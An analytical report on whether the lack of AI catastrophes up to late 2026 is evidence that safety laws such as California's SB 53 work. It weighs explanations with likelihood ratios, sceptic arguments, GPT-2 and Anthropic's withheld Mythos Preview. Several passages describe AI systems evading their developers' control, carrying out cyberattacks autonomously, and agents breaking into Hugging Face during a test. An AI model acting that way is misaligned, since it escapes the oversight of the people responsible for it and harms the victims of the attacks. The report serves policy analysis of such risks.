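# Why the absence of AI catastrophes cannot show that AI safety regulation works

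## The record so far and three explanations of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently those behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that aim to prevent such models from killing large numbers of people or destroying property on a huge scale. These laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage the danger and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Developers also take precautions that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or training it to refuse to help with weapons. In this report, "safeguards" means everything developers do to prevent harm, and "regulation" includes only binding law.

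By early December 2026, no publicly known event had met the American laws' definition of catastrophic harm. People draw different lessons from this record, much as they did when the Y2K computer bug caused little disruption on 1 January 2000. Some take it as a sign that the rules and safeguards work, others conclude that they were never needed, and a third group thinks the danger is real but has not yet struck. The record does very little to settle which group is right, partly because the laws are young and partly because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence.

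### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The key term is "catastrophic risk", and its definition combines a test of size with a test of conduct. On size, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. On conduct, a frontier model must have done at least one of these things:

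- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model here is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Strictly speaking, the definition describes a "foreseeable and material" risk to which the developer's work on the model materially contributes. Harm resulting from such a risk is a "critical safety incident", which is what "catastrophe" means here, and the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

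The definition excludes a good deal of harm. Deaths spread over many separate incidents do not amount to a catastrophe, however many people die. Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, so a lawful military strike that killed hundreds of people with a model's help would not count. Neither would harm from information that anyone could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

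New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, now has the same definition. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the legislature replaced its earlier harm term with California's "catastrophic risk". New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) matches SB 53 on the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds and the three kinds of conduct. A separate clause of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not count lost share value as property damage. A stock-market fall after an AI incident would therefore not cross the threshold by itself, even if shares lost far more than a billion dollars in value.

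The EU has no such number, so nobody can check the European record against a death toll. The strictest duties in its AI Act for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of risk that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. Manipulation has no counterpart in the American definitions. The closest the Code comes to a scale of severity is its reporting deadlines, which are two days for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe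 as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which they consider consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan.

### What is known to have happened

The closest case to an AI catastrophe is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The thieves used AI and took six times the statutory sum.

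The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) is based on Binance's own account of the theft. In June the attackers reached an engineer who downloaded a tampered copy of the installer Homebrew while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance caught that intrusion, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September they posed as executives offering a job and persuaded another employee to download a coding assignment that infected his computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the devices of two more engineers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script that drained the wallets. The FBI attributed the theft to hackers linked to North Korea, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*.

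The theft easily passes the size test. Even without the roughly $2.85 billion that companies have frozen or intercepted, about $3.5 billion remains. It fails the conduct test, at least on what Binance has published. Nobody made a weapon. People planned the operation over months, chose the victims and ran the script, so it is hard to call it conduct without human oversight. Evasion of control is a little less clear. A lawyer could argue that a tool that obeys a thief has escaped its user's control, though "evading" more naturally describes something the model does than something thieves do to it.

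It is also unclear how much the AI tool mattered. In *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, Yaffe-Bellany and Volz quote Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, who thinks North Korea had people capable of this before AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, likewise treats AI as something that will soon make such thefts worse. But AI could still have contributed materially to a crime that was possible without it. Binance's findings are preliminary, and neither The Block nor Fakti names the model behind the tool. If investigators found that the tool had broken into the engineers' devices largely on its own, the case for calling this a catastrophe would be much stronger. By a looser test that requires only AI involvement and losses of over a billion dollars, the clean record ended on 29 October.

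Several other events in 2026 involved something like the prohibited conduct, but without the damage. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during a cybersecurity test. GeekWeek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* covers a Google report on what it calls the first fully autonomous cyberattack. A suspected Russian-speaking operator had set up an agent that turned security patches into working attacks and stole data, often targeting French websites. GeekWeek gives no figure for the damage. TechRadar's *Hackers are using AI to launch so many attacks* includes breaches at the CIA and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and in both cases the intruders seem to have missed the most sensitive data. TechRadar blames hasty updates, not attacks, for the November outages that hit banks,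 Microsoft services and American air traffic control.

The evidence on deaths is more indirect. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, had reached entry 1697 by September 2026, but its size is little guide to deaths because it includes cases like entry 1697, in which a police officer tracked a woman with a licence-plate reader. Better evidence is that people with every reason to point to a catastrophe speak of it as still ahead. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, said of such events in November 2026, "So far they're occurring in cyberspace" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*). In a lecture in Toronto the same month, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, described seeing "roughly the things we might expect to see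 shortly before something really bad", as quoted in Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

All of this concerns only the public record. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. An incident with more than 50 deaths could hardly stay secret, but a model's part in it could if the culprit had used the model in private and kept quiet about it.

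### When the rules began to bind

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Neither law took effect when it was signed. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

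| Rule | Enforceable from | Time in force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 11 months |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 4 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | none |

If the record starts in January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it is almost four years long, and for about three of those years none of these rules was enforceable. Few if any models reached 10^26 operations before 2025, so hardly anything could have met the legal definition earlier. It is therefore fair to start the record in 2025, which shortens it to about two years, and California's law covers the second.

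China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since August 2023, but Zhang and colleagues judge that the rules are aimed mainly at content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

Even in 2026, it is also hard to credit the law for an absence of catastrophes. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law made publication compulsory and standardised it. The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 could therefore be due to SB 53 or to practices the developers already had, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

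### Three explanations

The first explanation, *effective rules*, is that frontier AI is dangerous and that regulation and safeguards have kept the danger down. Given the dates above, its defenders must attribute most of the record to voluntary safeguards.

The second explanation is *unnecessary rules*, in which current models were never likely to cause a catastrophe, so the record would have been clean even without precautions.

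The third explanation is *luck*, meaning that frontier AI is dangerous and the rules have done little about it, but no catastrophe has happened yet. The word is slightly misleading because it suggests that the world has escaped something probable. If the annual risk, meaning the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year, is 5%, three years in a row without one are the normal outcome. Christiano's remark about what precedes "something really bad" fits this explanation.

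The explanations can also be combined. The danger might be real but smaller than the warnings suggest, and safeguards might remove part of it. The explanations are easier to compare separately, and the same arithmetic applies to combinations.

### What a likelihood ratio is

The standard tool for comparing explanations is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence for either explanation over the other. A ratio of 10 means someone who thought them equally probable should now think the first ten times as probable as the second.

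To see how each explanation bears on the clean record, we can assign it a constant annual risk, with 5% under luck, 1% under effective rules and 0.1% under unnecessary rules. These figures are invented, although 5% is not far from what some experts estimate. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* reports Christiano's September 2026 estimates of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. He admits that these estimates are subjective, and they concern a different and probably worse kind of event than the one in the statutes.

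The probability of a clean year is one minus the annual risk, and the probability of three clean years is that number cubed. Under the luck explanation, this is 0.95³, or about 0.857. If someone starts with a one-third belief in each explanation, their new belief in each is the probability of three clean years under that explanation divided by the sum of all three probabilities. The sum is about 2.825, so the new belief in luck is 0.857 / 2.825, or 30%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a single year in which a catastrophe happens.

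| Explanation | Annual risk | Probability of three clean years | Belief after three clean years | Belief after one year with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 5% | 0.857 | 30% | 82% |
| Effective rules | 1% | 0.970 | 34% | 16% |
| Unnecessary rules | 0.1% | 0.997 | 35% | 2% |

Three years without a catastrophe barely change the beliefs, which go from 33% each to 30% for luck, 34% for effective rules and 35% for unnecessary rules (all rounded). A single catastrophe would change the same starting beliefs to 82%, 16% and 2%. The difference comes from the likelihood ratios. All three explanations make a quiet period probable, so the largest ratio that three clean years can produce here is 0.997 / 0.857, or about 1.16. A catastrophe is 50 times as probable under luck as under unnecessary rules (5% versus 0.1% a year).

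A clean record therefore barely changes people's starting beliefs. Someone who begins at 80% for luck and 10% for each of the other two explanations ends three quiet years at about 78%, 11% and 11%. This is a large part of why reasonable people can look at the same record for years without coming any closer to agreement. The quiet years would also make little difference to what people believed after a catastrophe. If one came in the fourth year, someone who started with equal belief in all three explanations would put luck at 80%, compared with 82% without the three clean years.

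The example also favors regulation too much, because it assumes that the rules were in place for all three years. If they applied only in the third, the annual risk in the first two years is 5% under effective rules, the same as under luck. Equal starting beliefs then end at about 31% for luck, 33% for effective rules and 36% for unnecessary rules. Years without a catastrophe before a law takes effect raise the probability that the danger was small, but they are no evidence about whether the law works. One can reasonably reply that voluntary safeguards were already reducing the risk in those years, but then the credit belongs to the safeguards rather than the law.

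### Why silence favours the lowest risk

In both versions of the example, the clean record supports the explanation that the rules were unnecessary more than the explanation that they were effective. This does not depend on the numbers chosen, because a clean period of any length is most probable under the explanation with the lowest annual risk. "It was never dangerous" is almost by definition that explanation, since rules that work against a real danger will normally leave some of it behind. The record can at most support the two explanations equally, which happens only if the rules reduce the risk to what it would have been had AI been harmless. In that case, no number of quiet years could distinguish them.

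Each year without a catastrophe makes it slightly more likely that the rules work than that we have been lucky, but it also makes it slightly more likely that the rules were unnecessary than that they work. The second effect is tiny (three clean years favor unnecessary rules over effective ones by a ratio of about 1.03), but more clean years never reverse it. Supporters of regulation therefore can't cite the clean record as proof that the rules work. They need some other reason to believe that the danger existed.

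Similarly, a catastrophe should seriously reduce confidence in the rules but would not prove them useless, though opponents would be tempted to say it did. In the example, one catastrophe raises the probability of the luck explanation to 82% and leaves effective rules at 16%, about half their earlier probability. Rules that cut the annual risk from 5% to 1% do a great deal of good but still leave about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade. Someone with strong independent grounds for confidence in the rules should remain more confident after a catastrophe. Suppose they are sure that AI is dangerous and put 80% on the rules working. One catastrophe is five times as probable if the rules do nothing, so it lowers that probability to about 44%.

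## The view that the danger was exaggerated

People who think the danger was exaggerated usually start from history rather than from the absence of AI catastrophes. They argue that earlier generations also expected technology to ruin them, and it didn't. If that history is relevant to AI, it gives a separate reason to think the danger was small all along, which a few years without a catastrophe can't do.

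### The argument from failed predictions

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, gives a short version of the argument. John Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that governments overrate threats, lists past predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of "everything we call life" was close. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, predicted a nuclear war and wrote, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it". The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller thinks people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and that as those fears subsided "cosmic alarmists were left with AI".

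With what other writers add, the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. For a century, serious people have forecast that some technology or trend would destroy civilisation or kill on a vast scale.
2. Almost none of it happened.
3. Specific warnings about AI have failed too, GPT-2 being the usual example.
4. Anyone can download AI models on which no safeguard can be enforced, and those models have caused no catastrophe either.
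5. So today's warnings are probably exaggerated, and the record would have been clean without any rules.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a magazine essay from April 2026, tries to explain the first two steps. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each expected to end civilisation, and the essay concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It argues that the Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear of this kind, that the Victorian worry about coal running out hardly spread beyond intellectuals, and that the expectation of technological ruin spread through Western society only after 1918. On this account, a traumatic war created the fear, and people have since applied it to one technology after another, so the strength of the fear would be little evidence of the danger. In support, TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic!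 It's always been like this!* cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, in which the volume of media coverage predicted public fear but the actual risk did not.

I think this is the best part of the sceptical case, but it proves less than sceptics want. If fear doesn't track danger, it is evidence of neither danger nor safety. TechCentral.ie also concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, which it calls a new development. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* replies that this should make us more suspicious, because the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of its own genius. The occasion was the resignation in September 2026 of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Prospect complains that hardly anyone asked where his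 claims came from, which is a fair criticism of the coverage. But a witness with a stake in the industry can still be right, and Coxon had just given up his job.

Others dismiss the danger without arguing the point. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that this death "is not coming" and that everyone who tells the story is selling something. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. His list of panics includes famine, overpopulation and peak oil.

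Writers on the left and the right often compared fears about AI to Y2K in 2026. *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) and *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) make the comparison in their titles. Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, writes that the arguments he hears sound as if "Y2K was infected by covid". Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, is more careful and criticises the spending: "The Y2K bug was real, but fear created a spending frenzy." Programmers repaired a great deal of code before 2000, so the comparison helps the sceptic only if most of that work was unnecessary.

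Many sceptics want governments to regulate harms that people have observed. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* grants that existential risk deserves some attention but says that "proven methods" for disruptive technology should be applied to the AI we already have. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks whether governments should divert effort to risks that nobody can quantify, since forecasts beyond about five years are nearly useless for policy. Regulating observed harms works well when they are frequent, as with biased hiring software, because regulators learn from the first cases what to forbid, but for a catastrophe it means waiting until the first one happens.

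### A more careful position

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a different claim from the sceptics above, with whom the two are often grouped. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because institutions adopt new methods slowly, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

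This argument does not depend on a list of failed predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect accidents and misuse. They want defences where harm would occur, such as better-protected computer systems, and more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. They oppose drastic policies based on speculative dangers, particularly limits on who may have powerful models. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people next year would therefore be hard to reconcile with Messer's view but not with theirs. In terms of the three explanations, theirs is a mixture in which the danger is moderate and ordinary precautions reduce it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a similar position, holding that the existential risk is not pressing but that developers must eventually face it.

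### GPT-2

The best-known failed warning about AI came from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and concerned its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, described a program that could write coherent paragraphs, and said the company would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". Packt Hub reported that OpenAI had in mind misleading news articles and fake or phishing content produced on a large scale.

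OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as its predecessor, as Shibuya (2022) explains in *GPT-2*. It also withheld the data and the training code. It published a version 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and in May it adopted a "staged release", publishing a version about a quarter of the full size. A half-size version followed in August. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI's reasoning that staggering the releases left time for risk analysis and that findings from smaller models could inform decisions on larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company would release the full model within a few months unless its research partners' findings, or misuse of the half-size version, changed the plan.

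*How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August report, says the company found no malicious uses of the versions of GPT-2 then available. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Opinion had been divided at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to know the answer. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent. Five groups had replicated the full model by August. OpenAI's caution therefore can't explain much of the absence of harm, though it might explain a little, since some of the five groups staged their own releases. The staged release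 of GPT-2 is a clear example of an unnecessary precaution.

The GPT-2 case is a poor example of a failed prediction of doom, however. OpenAI worried about spam and fake news, and it called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", overstates the reason the company gave. The finding of no misuse is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. Someone who quietly used it to write phishing messages would probably have escaped notice. Mass-produced fake content did arrive a few years later, from better models. OpenAI was wrong by a fair margin about which model would produce it, but the worry was reasonable.

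Commentators compared GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, when Anthropic withheld it in April 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019. But the articles that open with GPT-2 tend to take the new warnings seriously. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* recalls the episode and says that Amodei's warnings "should not be dismissed". LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;* notes that far stronger systems followed GPT-2 without Armageddon, but adds that he may be right this time. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* explains that Anthropic could point to thousands of vulnerabilities its model had already found, whereas OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2 were mostly speculative.

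The harmlessness of one model is a little evidence about a stronger one if danger grows smoothly with ability, since each harmless model then makes a sudden disaster from the next less likely. But hacking ability has not grown smoothly. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview produced 181. Those are the company's own figures, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, described a similar jump from outside the company. He said the AI-written security reports he received were junk, and rather funny, for months before "the world switched".

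### Models that nobody can supervise

The sceptic has a better argument about the present. Some developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so that anyone can run the models on their own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Meta did with its LLaMA models. After that, the developer can't monitor users, cut off a criminal's access, or stop someone from retraining the model to comply with dangerous requests. LiFO adds that the labs that publish their models, especially Chinese ones, tend to put less effort into safeguards. If safeguards were the only thing preventing a catastrophe, we might expect these open-weight models to have caused one by now, but as far as anyone knows, they haven't.

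This is close to having a control group, and it strengthens the sceptic's case, though only slightly. With the invented figures used earlier, three years without a catastrophe favoured the view that the rules are unnecessary over the view that they are effective by a ratio of only 1.03. But if open-weight models are as capable as closed ones, safeguards on the closed ones barely reduce the total risk. Three such years are then about as probable with those safeguards as by luck alone, and the ratio rises to 1.16.

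The condition about capability is a problem for the argument. Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed models. If they trail by a year, their lack of catastrophes suggests that last year's closed models would have been fairly safe without safeguards, but it is very little evidence about this year's. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, nobody had published the weights of a model known to match it. LiFO expects competitors to reach that level eventually. If models that strong were freely available for a few years without a catastrophe, sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

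If a criminal runs a model at home, its developer also has no log of the use, so investigators may never learn that a model helped. Many open-weight models were trained with too little computing power to fall under California's law, so a disaster involving one of them would not count as a catastrophe under that law.

### How the list was chosen

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the standard reply to the historical argument. When someone argued that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out fine, he answered that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda. He thinks nobody has shown that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, which the argument requires. A hand-picked example proves almost nothing, because everyone already knew that at least one such case existed. A fair sample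 of past worries would be slightly better evidence. Alexander admits that his own side also hand-picks examples when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one.

His list is as hand-picked as the coffee example. Some of his cases are neglected dangers, which show that people can miss a disaster, but the sceptic is asking how often a disaster follows when people do warn of one. Answering that requires a record of all the warnings, including those that came true, and nobody in this debate has assembled one.

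Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* shows how much the choice of examples can determine the conclusion. It takes nine panics from an online timeline, over technologies such as writing, the bicycle and the Kodak camera, and observes that all nine technologies are now part of ordinary life. But a technology that justified the fear would have been banned or abandoned, as leaded petrol was, so it would not be part of ordinary life now. The Kodak's critics worried about privacy rather than mass death, and it's hard to say they were wrong.

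The more serious entries have problems too, because sceptics and their critics file the same events under different headings.

| Warning | Why a sceptic counts it as failed | What complicates this |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will destroy European civilisation (after 1918) | Civilisation survived (Mueller) | Astral Codex Ten counts the Second World War as a prophecy of mass death that came true; Palladium credits some forecasters with foreseeing terror bombing |
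| A pandemic will kill tens of millions (2019) | Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years (CSIS) | A pandemic began within about a year |
| Nuclear war is coming (1979) | It never came (Mueller) | CSIS considers this danger to have been real, and reduced by dismantling weapons |
| Coffee houses will breed revolution | Coffee is harmless | Revolutionaries did organise in coffee houses, according to Astral Codex Ten |

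Much of the disagreement is about how large a disaster must be to count. Sceptics judge a warning by its most extreme version, and by that standard a pandemic warning would count as wrong even though Covid-19 killed seven million people. That is 140,000 times the 50 deaths specified in the American AI laws. A history of failed predictions that civilisation would end is therefore weak evidence about the much smaller events those laws aim to prevent.

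The forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them. Fear of another great war helped to produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and Mueller himself endorses a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, the history supports restraint at least as well as it supports indifference. Mueller could reply that he is arguing against fatalism. That is a good reply to Morgenthau, who thought nothing could be done, but a weak argument against a reporting law.

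Palladium, the most candid of the sceptical pieces here, says that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, apart from the pattern of earlier panics. For example, the Royal Society looked into grey goo, the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world, and found the scenario too remote to concern regulators. Examining the mechanism did far more to settle the matter than a list of earlier panics could have done.

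### Forecasts without dates

A prediction can be shown to have failed only if it gives a date. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that climate forecasts came with dates, the dates passed, and the demands stayed. Most AI forecasts have not reached their dates yet. Techdirt's *2024*, a critical collection, quotes the AI executive Connor Leahy as "not even sure we'll get out of this decade", and Coxon also spoke of the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years. None of these deadlines has passed. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' forecasts were "nearly without exception, wrong". But Mock's main example is a danger they failed to anticipate, namely how the American government would behave once it wanted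 the technology. Marcus goes on to warn that unreliable AI in war could kill thousands or millions of people.

Mueller's sharper complaint is that today's alarmists are "cagey". If nothing happens in the next decade, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct that one quiet decade can't refute them, but it should count slightly against them. A quiet decade has a probability of 90% on their view and nearly 100% on Mueller's, so someone who began undecided between the two should end at about 47% for the alarmists and 53% for Mueller. If ten independent warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster would occur about 35% of the time. The same history counts heavily against Morgenthau, who made a much bolder claim.

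Suppose we grant the sceptic ten comparable warnings, all of them false. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the probability that the eleventh comes true at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The rule assumes that we began with no idea how often such warnings come true, and a sceptic can reasonably object that this is too generous to the people giving the warnings. Still, ten false warnings alone leave the estimate close to the figure Mueller finds extravagant. A hundred would lower it to about 1%, but they would all have to be comparable, and warnings about the bicycle are not.

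### The survivorship objection

The last objection concerns predictions that everyone will die. Any list of such predictions will contain only failures, because if one had come true, no one would be left to compile the list. The probability of finding only failures is 100% whether extinction was very likely or almost impossible, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the list is no evidence either way. Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) observes that the Doomsday Clock has not reached midnight since 1947. This argument is open to the same objection to the extent that midnight means the end of everyone. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the zero base rate of human extinction but calls it "only mild comfort".

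The sceptic has two good answers to this objection. First, most of the failed forecasts were not about extinction. Famine, pollution and overpopulation would have left plenty of people alive to report that the forecasts had been right, as Alexander himself points out about overpopulation. Second, the objection does not apply to the absence of AI catastrophes, because an accident that killed 51 people would leave about eight billion others who could report it.

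A sceptic can also argue that if technology had a substantial chance of killing everyone each decade, it should have produced many partial disasters, which survivors could count. This seems right to me, and it preserves much of the historical argument. But the sceptic must then count the Second World War and Covid-19 as partial disasters.

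## The view that safeguards have worked

Predictions of disaster can fail because the forecaster was wrong or because people acted on the warning. Those who credit safeguards with the absence of AI catastrophes favor the second explanation. They often appeal to the preparedness paradox: when people prepare well for a danger, little harm follows, which makes the danger look small and the preparation wasteful.

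The paradox is a good reason not to treat a clean record as proof that the danger was exaggerated, but it isn't evidence that any particular precaution worked. Showing that a precaution worked requires separate evidence that the danger existed and that the precaution reduced it. Scientists have both kinds of evidence for the ozone layer. For AI, defenders of safeguards have decent evidence of danger in one case and very little evidence of how much the precautions reduced it.

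### The paradox and its names

The idea is much older than the term "preparedness paradox". In the Book of Jonah, the prophet runs away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he fears that the people will repent and God will forgive them. When he finally delivers the message, they repent and God spares the city. Such a warning is usually called a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. The preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. A visitor who found Nineveh unharmed a year later might have thought that Jonah's warning was mistaken.

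General Omar Bradley used the phrase "preparedness paradox" at a congressional hearing in 1949 to mean that America had to prepare for war but could bankrupt itself by doing so. The present meaning became common during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people questioned the restrictions because the predicted deaths had not occurred.

Many people then called the same thing the "prevention paradox", a term epidemiologists use for a different idea. That idea goes back to Geoffrey Rose's 1981 paper on heart disease, *Strategy of prevention*. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains it as the fact that a policy can be brilliant for a population but only marginally useful to any individual in it. This happens because few people are at high risk, so most cases of a disease often occur among the many people at low or moderate risk. Suppose 1,000 people each have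 a 10% chance of a heart attack and 99,000 others each have a 1% chance. The first group will have about 100 heart attacks and the second about 990. Halving everyone's risk would prevent about 545 heart attacks, but only about one in 200 of the 99,000 would benefit.

In both paradoxes, the people who benefit can't tell that they did. An epidemiologist can still compare the number of heart attacks in towns with and without the policy, but we have only one world in which to count AI catastrophes, and none have happened.

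### Claude Mythos Preview

The best AI example so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile people, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It expected the abilities to spread because they came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which its rivals were also making.

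Project Glasswing was the plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

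Developers quickly repaired the flaws that Anthropic used as examples. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. An attacker could also combine several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer. But at launch, Anthropic acknowledged that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

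The company published results on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these, found that 91% were real and confirmed 62% as serious.

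Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had patches. Anthropic said that most of its usual 90-day repair period remained, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Later figures suggest that overload was a major cause of the delay. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had confirmed patches for 97 of the 1,596 flaws of any severity that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May, or 6%. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck found that 202 of the 2,736 entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger had been fixed, or 7%. These counts appear to leave out most repairs that companies made to their own products, where patching is easier.

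### What the critics said

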